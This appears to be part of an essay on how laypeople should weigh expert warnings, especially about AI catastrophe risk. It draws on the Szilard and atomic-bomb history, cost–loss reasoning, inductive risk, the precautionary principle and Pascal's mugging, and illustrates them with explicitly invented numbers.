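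Nuclear reactors may be a closer comparison. Russell mentions Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and says that the world added nuclear capacity about a tenth as fast between 1991 and 2010 as in the years just before Chernobyl. He wants AI researchers to treat control as a normal part of engineering, as nuclear engineers do. LeCun could cite the same history, since people survived those accidents and learned from them. The comparison with 1939 works better for a different fear, that governments or criminals will use AI as a weapon and it will do what they ask.

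### Who are the doubters now?

Someone who trusted the most famous physicists in 1933 would have dismissed atomic power. As of 2026, the most famous AI researchers disagree about the danger of AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of it, while Yann LeCun is reassuring. Stuart Russell complained in 2019 that the field was putting a great deal of effort into denying the risk. That is much less true now. In a later survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

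The warning about AI has more expert support than Szilard's had, so its supporters have less need for a story about experts being wrong. Sceptics can also use that story against them, by arguing that if eminent physicists could misjudge their own subject, so can Hinton.

Fermi and the median surveyed researcher both gave a probability of 10%, but Fermi was estimating an early step, whether a chain reaction could work at all, while the survey asked about the final outcome. Today's median researcher therefore appears considerably more worried than Fermi was.

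### Money, secrecy and gradual release

When Szilard needed $2,000 for radium, his wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that the experiment would work. In July 1939 the Navy told him it had almost no way to fund such research. AI companies have the opposite problem. *Stuart Russell Says AI Could Turn Humans 'Into Less Than A Human'* (Gairola, 2026) reports Russell's view that their chief executives understand the dangers but feel trapped by pressure from investors. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports his warning that the race between the companies could end in human extinction.

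Niels Bohr doubted the bomb largely because he thought nobody would make the necessary effort. There is much less reason for that doubt about AI, because companies are already investing heavily in it. The step from what could be built to what will be built is therefore more secure for AI than it was for the bomb in 1939. But the investment doesn't only increase the risk, since it also gives companies a reason to sell products that behave well.

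The public can see more of the argument now than it could during the war. Anyone can use many of the leading AI systems, and outside researchers test them. But companies keep some of their work private. As Yudkowsky rightly points out, the most advanced project determines when a breakthrough happens, and people outside it may have no idea how close it is. In December 1942, when Fermi's reactor was running in a squash court in Chicago, a physicist who knew nothing of the project could have sincerely said that atomic power was decades away.

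Gradual release is probably the most reassuring difference. The first test of an atomic bomb came three weeks before Hiroshima, while people have used AI systems for years and companies have had many chances to correct them. How reassuring this is depends on whether dangerous behaviour would appear early and in a mild form. A lump of uranium-235 below the critical mass never explodes, so even repeated tests of it would not show that a larger lump could. Physicists could calculate the critical mass from theory, but if AI has a similar threshold, nobody knows how to calculate it.

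### A case chosen because the warning came true

People remember Szilard because the atomic bomb was built. Wellerstein wondered whether a visionary is simply a crank who later turns out to be right, and people mostly forget the cranks who turn out to be wrong. Anyone who hears Szilard used as an example should therefore consider that he may have been chosen because he was right.

Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that experts are wrong in 1% or in 5% of the cases where they confidently dismiss a danger. The listener's credence in a newly dismissed danger is then 3%. How much one failure should change it depends on how someone found that failure:

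| What the listener learns | Credence in the next danger that experts confidently dismiss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0% |
| One dismissal, picked at random, was wrong | 4.3% |
| Someone searched 100 dismissals and found at least one that was wrong | 3.4% |
| Someone searched 1,000 dismissals and found at least one that was wrong | 3.0% |

In the last row the listener would have expected the search to succeed at either error rate, so the example carries almost no information.

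The numbers are invented. The case matters more to someone who takes experts' certainty literally. Ord and colleagues argued that the tiny risk calculated in a safety report doesn't include the chance that the expert made a mistake. Allowing for mistakes like Rutherford's can multiply the expert's figure many times and still leave the danger very unlikely. Someone who already gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance has no reason to raise that estimate because of Szilard.

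The comparison fits false warnings as well as true ones. In his 2014 essay, Russell mentioned grey goo and strangelets alongside AI. In 2008, a critic of the Large Hadron Collider could just as aptly have quoted Rutherford's "moonshine" and asked why anyone should trust physicists who call something impossible, yet the collider has not destroyed the earth.

### Which lessons carry over to AI?

An expert's failure to see how anyone would do something is weak evidence that nobody will, particularly when the expert hasn't measured anything. This was true of physicists in the 1930s, and there is no reason it should be less true of AI researchers, whose tools change faster. A non-specialist can ask confident doubters which measurement their doubt relies on, and can also ask them Yudkowsky's question about the next two years. People who issue warnings should have to answer that question too, by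 saying what they expect to see if they are right.

It also still matters which link an expert doubts. Bohr was right about the physics but wrong about what a government would pay for. An AI researcher who says that companies would never release a dangerous system, or who is sure that governments won't intervene, may be making the same sort of mistake.

The story doesn't support several other lessons that people take from it. Expert ridicule doesn't make a warning more likely to be true, since experts ridicule plenty of bad ideas. The six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb don't help predict how long advanced AI will take. The case also doesn't show that an early warning prevents a disaster, because Szilard's side built the weapon he had warned about and then used it.

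Physicists who had doubted that a chain reaction was possible could look at the neutron measurements of March 1939 and change their minds within weeks. Waiting for a similar experiment on AI is perhaps the most tempting mistake, because unless someone finds a quantity that plays the same role, there may never be a result that both LeCun and Yampolskiy would accept as settling the question.

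## When should you act on a warning you cannot check?

Governments, companies and voters have to decide what to do about AI while Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy still disagree. They can do so because acting on a warning that is probably false is sometimes sensible. Most people who insure their house don't expect it to burn down. Isidor Rabi made the same point when he told Fermi that a 10% chance wasn't remote for something that might kill them.

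### Weighing the cost against the loss

Under the cost–loss rule, a person takes a precaution when the probability of the danger, multiplied by the loss the precaution would avert, exceeds its cost. With *p* for the credence in the danger, *L* for the loss, *a* for the share of it that the precaution averts and *C* for the cost:

$$p \times a \times L > C, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad p > \frac{C}{a \times L}$$

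Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units, and that a precaution would use 10 units and halve that loss. The threshold for taking the precaution is then a credence of 10/500, or 2%. At a credence of 1%, the precaution averts 5 units on average, which is less than the 10 it uses. In the earlier example, one warning raised a listener's credence from 1% to about 7.5%. The precaution then averts about 37 units on average, so it is well worth taking even though the catastrophe is still unlikely.

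Someone who follows this rule will usually seem to have wasted their money. In that example, only 8 of the experts' 107 warnings about 1,000 technologies were right, so 99 of the precautions would be unnecessary. Taking the precaution after every warning would still avert 4,000 units in losses at a cost of 1,070. Taking it for all 1,000 technologies would avert only 5,000 at a cost of 10,000.

False alarms can also make people stop listening. Roulston and Smith (2004) found that when users dislike false alarms, forecasters can sometimes do more good by warning only at a probability above the cost–loss threshold. The advantage was greatest when forecasters could often be highly confident. Experts on unprecedented catastrophes can rarely be that confident, so they would probably gain less by waiting for a higher probability before warning.

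A listener doesn't always need an exact credence. If the threshold for acting is 2%, someone who can't decide between 5% and 20% can take the precaution anyway. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, but it doesn't help someone whose range runs from 0.01% to 10%. The threshold can also be wrong. If the precaution averts only 5% of the loss, the threshold rises to 20%, and an expert on the danger may know little about whether the precaution would work.

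### The value judgement inside a warning

Suppose two engineers both think that a dam has a 5% chance of failing. One gives a warning whenever the risk is above 2%, and the other only when it is above 20%. The town hears one warning and one reassurance, and mistakenly concludes that the experts disagree about the dam. The engineers disagree only about how much risk is worth a warning, and the townspeople may be better placed to judge that than either of them.

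*Inductive risk* is philosophers' term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded before they accepted that the first bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought about the question in that form.

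Perhaps scientists should report the probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that this probability is right. That seems too quick, because an engineer who says "about 5%, but it could be anything from 1% to 15%" has committed herself to much less than one who says "the dam is safe", and the town can apply its own threshold. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics have found real faults in Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Roulston and Smith favour giving probabilities because a forecaster who gives only a yes or no has to guess the users' costs and tolerance of false alarms.

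A better reply to the objection is that scientists make value judgements before they have any probability to report. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 couldn't all agree, so they took a majority vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless would miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while calling them all cancerous would make it look more dangerous. The pathologists could also recognise the rats on higher doses from other liver damage, so they could foresee which way their mistakes would bias the result.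 After the 1990 count, the state of Maine relaxed its rules on dioxin.

A regulator who sees only the final count can't undo those choices. People can also easily read too much into a statement that a study found no harm. The Dow study had 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose caused cancer in an extra 1% of rats, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 50 developed an extra tumour, so the study couldn't have distinguished that dose from a harmless one. More rats would reduce both kinds of error, but a study with 200 rats costs roughly $3 million.

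An expert's conclusion must still rest on evidence, and Douglas accepts that wanting dioxin to be safe is no evidence that it is. But a lay person who hears a warning or a reassurance can ask how likely the expert thinks the danger is, and at what probability the expert would say something different.

### Better safe than sorry?

The precautionary principle is an attempt to set a general standard for how much evidence people should need before they act. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed to a weak version, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In 1998 a group of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists produced a stronger version, the Wingspread statement. They held that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even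 before science has fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that this needn't mean proving with absolute certainty that the activity is safe.

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak version of the precautionary principle. He objects to the strong version because precautions carry risks too, so anyone who applied it consistently would have to forbid every option, including doing nothing. Long tests protect patients from bad drugs but also keep good drugs from them. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. A stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year, and might have saved as few as six lives or more than 100. Because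 poorer people tend to be less healthy, costly regulation may also cause deaths. Sunstein gives disputed estimates of one death for every $7 million to $50 million spent, which would mean between 4 and 29 deaths a year from the arsenic limit. He suspects that the principle seems workable only because people look at one risk at a time.

Some philosophers have tried to rescue the principle by turning it into a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, this would be foolish. If one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5, maximin favours the first, even if the second is 99% likely to pay 15. Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

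1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Buying insurance fits these conditions fairly well, but AI fits them badly, because many people care a lot about the medicines and wealth it might bring, and no country can guarantee a safe minimum by stopping on its own. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the conditions pick out easy cases, where most other rules would lead to the same choice, so they give little guidance when the trade-off is hard.

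Rules that sound equally cautious can lead to opposite choices. In an example the Internet Encyclopedia takes from Hansson, a lake is dying, and adding a chemical might save it but would harm animals that drink there. Losing the lake counts as −12 and harming the animals as −5. Maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if the chemical is added and fails. Minimising regret favours adding the chemical, because doing so is 5 worse than doing nothing if the chemical fails, while doing nothing is 7 worse than adding it if it works.

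Steel answers Sunstein by adjusting the precautionary principle to each case. People choose how severe a harm must be, how much evidence they need and what precaution should follow. The precaution has to be consistent, meaning that the same version of the principle doesn't also count against it, and efficient, meaning that people should prefer the less costly of the consistent precautions. For example, a rule of restricting anything that could plausibly cause a catastrophe would support a carbon tax, as long as the tax couldn't plausibly cause a catastrophe itself. Steel puts the cost of an effective tax at 1% to 3.5% of the world's economic output by 2050.

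This does answer the charge of paralysis. If acting and not acting might both be catastrophic, people following Steel's method would demand stronger evidence until only one of the two dangers met the standard. In practice they would be roughly comparing probabilities, so the method differs less from the cost–loss rule than it first appears to.

In a review also titled *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Manson objects that Steel never makes clear what counts as a catastrophe. Manson also worries about counting the same harm more than once if scientists use cautious methods and regulators then apply a cautious rule to the results. A layperson can make this mistake too. Suppose an expert's best guess is 5%, but she says 10% to be on the safe side. A listener who doubles that figure out of caution ends up at 20%.

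### When the stakes swamp the probability

The cost–loss rule can fail in the opposite way, by making people act on any warning. If the loss in the first example were a billion times greater, the threshold would fall from 2% to two in 100 billion. Anyone could then get others to act by describing a bigger disaster.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, the mugger will use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of this happening. On average, the deal would give him 100 extra happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

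Being more sceptical of bigger promises does not solve the problem if the scepticism grows only as fast as the complexity of the claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), points out that a few symbols can describe an unimaginably large number, so the mugger can always promise enough to outweigh the doubt.

People have proposed several limits. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues that some probabilities are too low to care about. The threshold is hard to set, though, because a thousand separate one-in-a-million risks add up to about one in a thousand, and someone who ignored each of them would miss the total. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposes a cap on the product of probability and value. It also observes that the mugger's claim should make other strange possibilities more likely, such as his being an evil tempter, so paying him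 might be as dangerous as refusing. Another option is to cap how much any outcome can count, however many lives or years it involves.

All such limits have a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working. To avoid this, the person has to refuse a vastly greater reward at some point because of a tiny extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

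Most serious warnings don't depend on solving this problem. A forum entry, also called *Pascal's mugging*, notes that people sometimes misapply the label to high-stakes cases where the probability isn't tiny. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, a 1% chance of extinction comes to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of precaution, while a one-in-a-billion chance comes to eight. This leaves out future generations, who matter a great deal on many views, but it is a useful check. If a precaution is worth taking only because of trillions of possible future people and a probability nobody can estimate, the listener is in much the same position as Pascal.

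### From a cheap test to a halt

Some responses to a warning cost far more than others, and the cheap ones require much less trust. In this table the loss is again 1,000 units and the other numbers are invented. The first row assumes that people run a perfectly reliable test and prepare only if it shows the danger is real.

| Response | Cost | Share of the loss averted | Credence needed to beat doing nothing | What the listener has to trust |
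|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a test | 0.1 | Half, by leading people to prepare | 0.02% | That the danger is possible and the test would detect it |
| Monitor | 1 | 10% | 1% | That there would be signs in time |
| Prepare | 10 | 50% | 2% | The expert's account of the harm |
| Restrict | 100 | 80% | 12.5% | That existing safeguards would fail and restrictions would work |
| Halt | 250 | All of it | 25% | Nearly every link in the argument, and that nobody else will carry on |

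A test can be worth running even if people have little trust in the warning, because they need to take the precaution only if the result is bad. At a credence of 1% in the warning, preparing isn't worthwhile, but the test would be worth up to 4.9 units. Szilard's neutron experiment in March 1939 cost $2,000 and took an afternoon, so it was worth doing even for someone who shared Fermi's doubts. The Internet Encyclopedia describes a similar idea in Randall's version of the precautionary principle, in which people should demand less evidence before trying a remedy if it is more likely to produce new evidence.

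Comparing each response with doing nothing makes the drastic ones look better than they are. Preparing costs 10 units and averts half the loss. Restricting costs 90 more and averts another 300, so it beats preparing only at a credence above 30%. By the same reasoning, halting beats restricting only above 75%.

How easily a precaution can be reversed matters as well as how much it costs. A government can cancel a monitoring programme next year. It can also lift a halt on a technology, but by then engineers will have left and some patients may have died waiting for a treatment. If better evidence is likely to arrive soon, it makes sense to favour the choice that is easier to undo, which will often mean delaying a new technology. But if the harm could happen before the evidence arrives, waiting may be irreversible.

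Monitoring and preparing may avert nothing if a catastrophe would come without warning signs and leave no survivors. Restricting then only has to be better than doing nothing, so the credence needed to justify it falls from 30% to 12.5%. This supports restricting AI development early, but it relies on the claim that there will be no useful warning signs, which a lay person can't check either.
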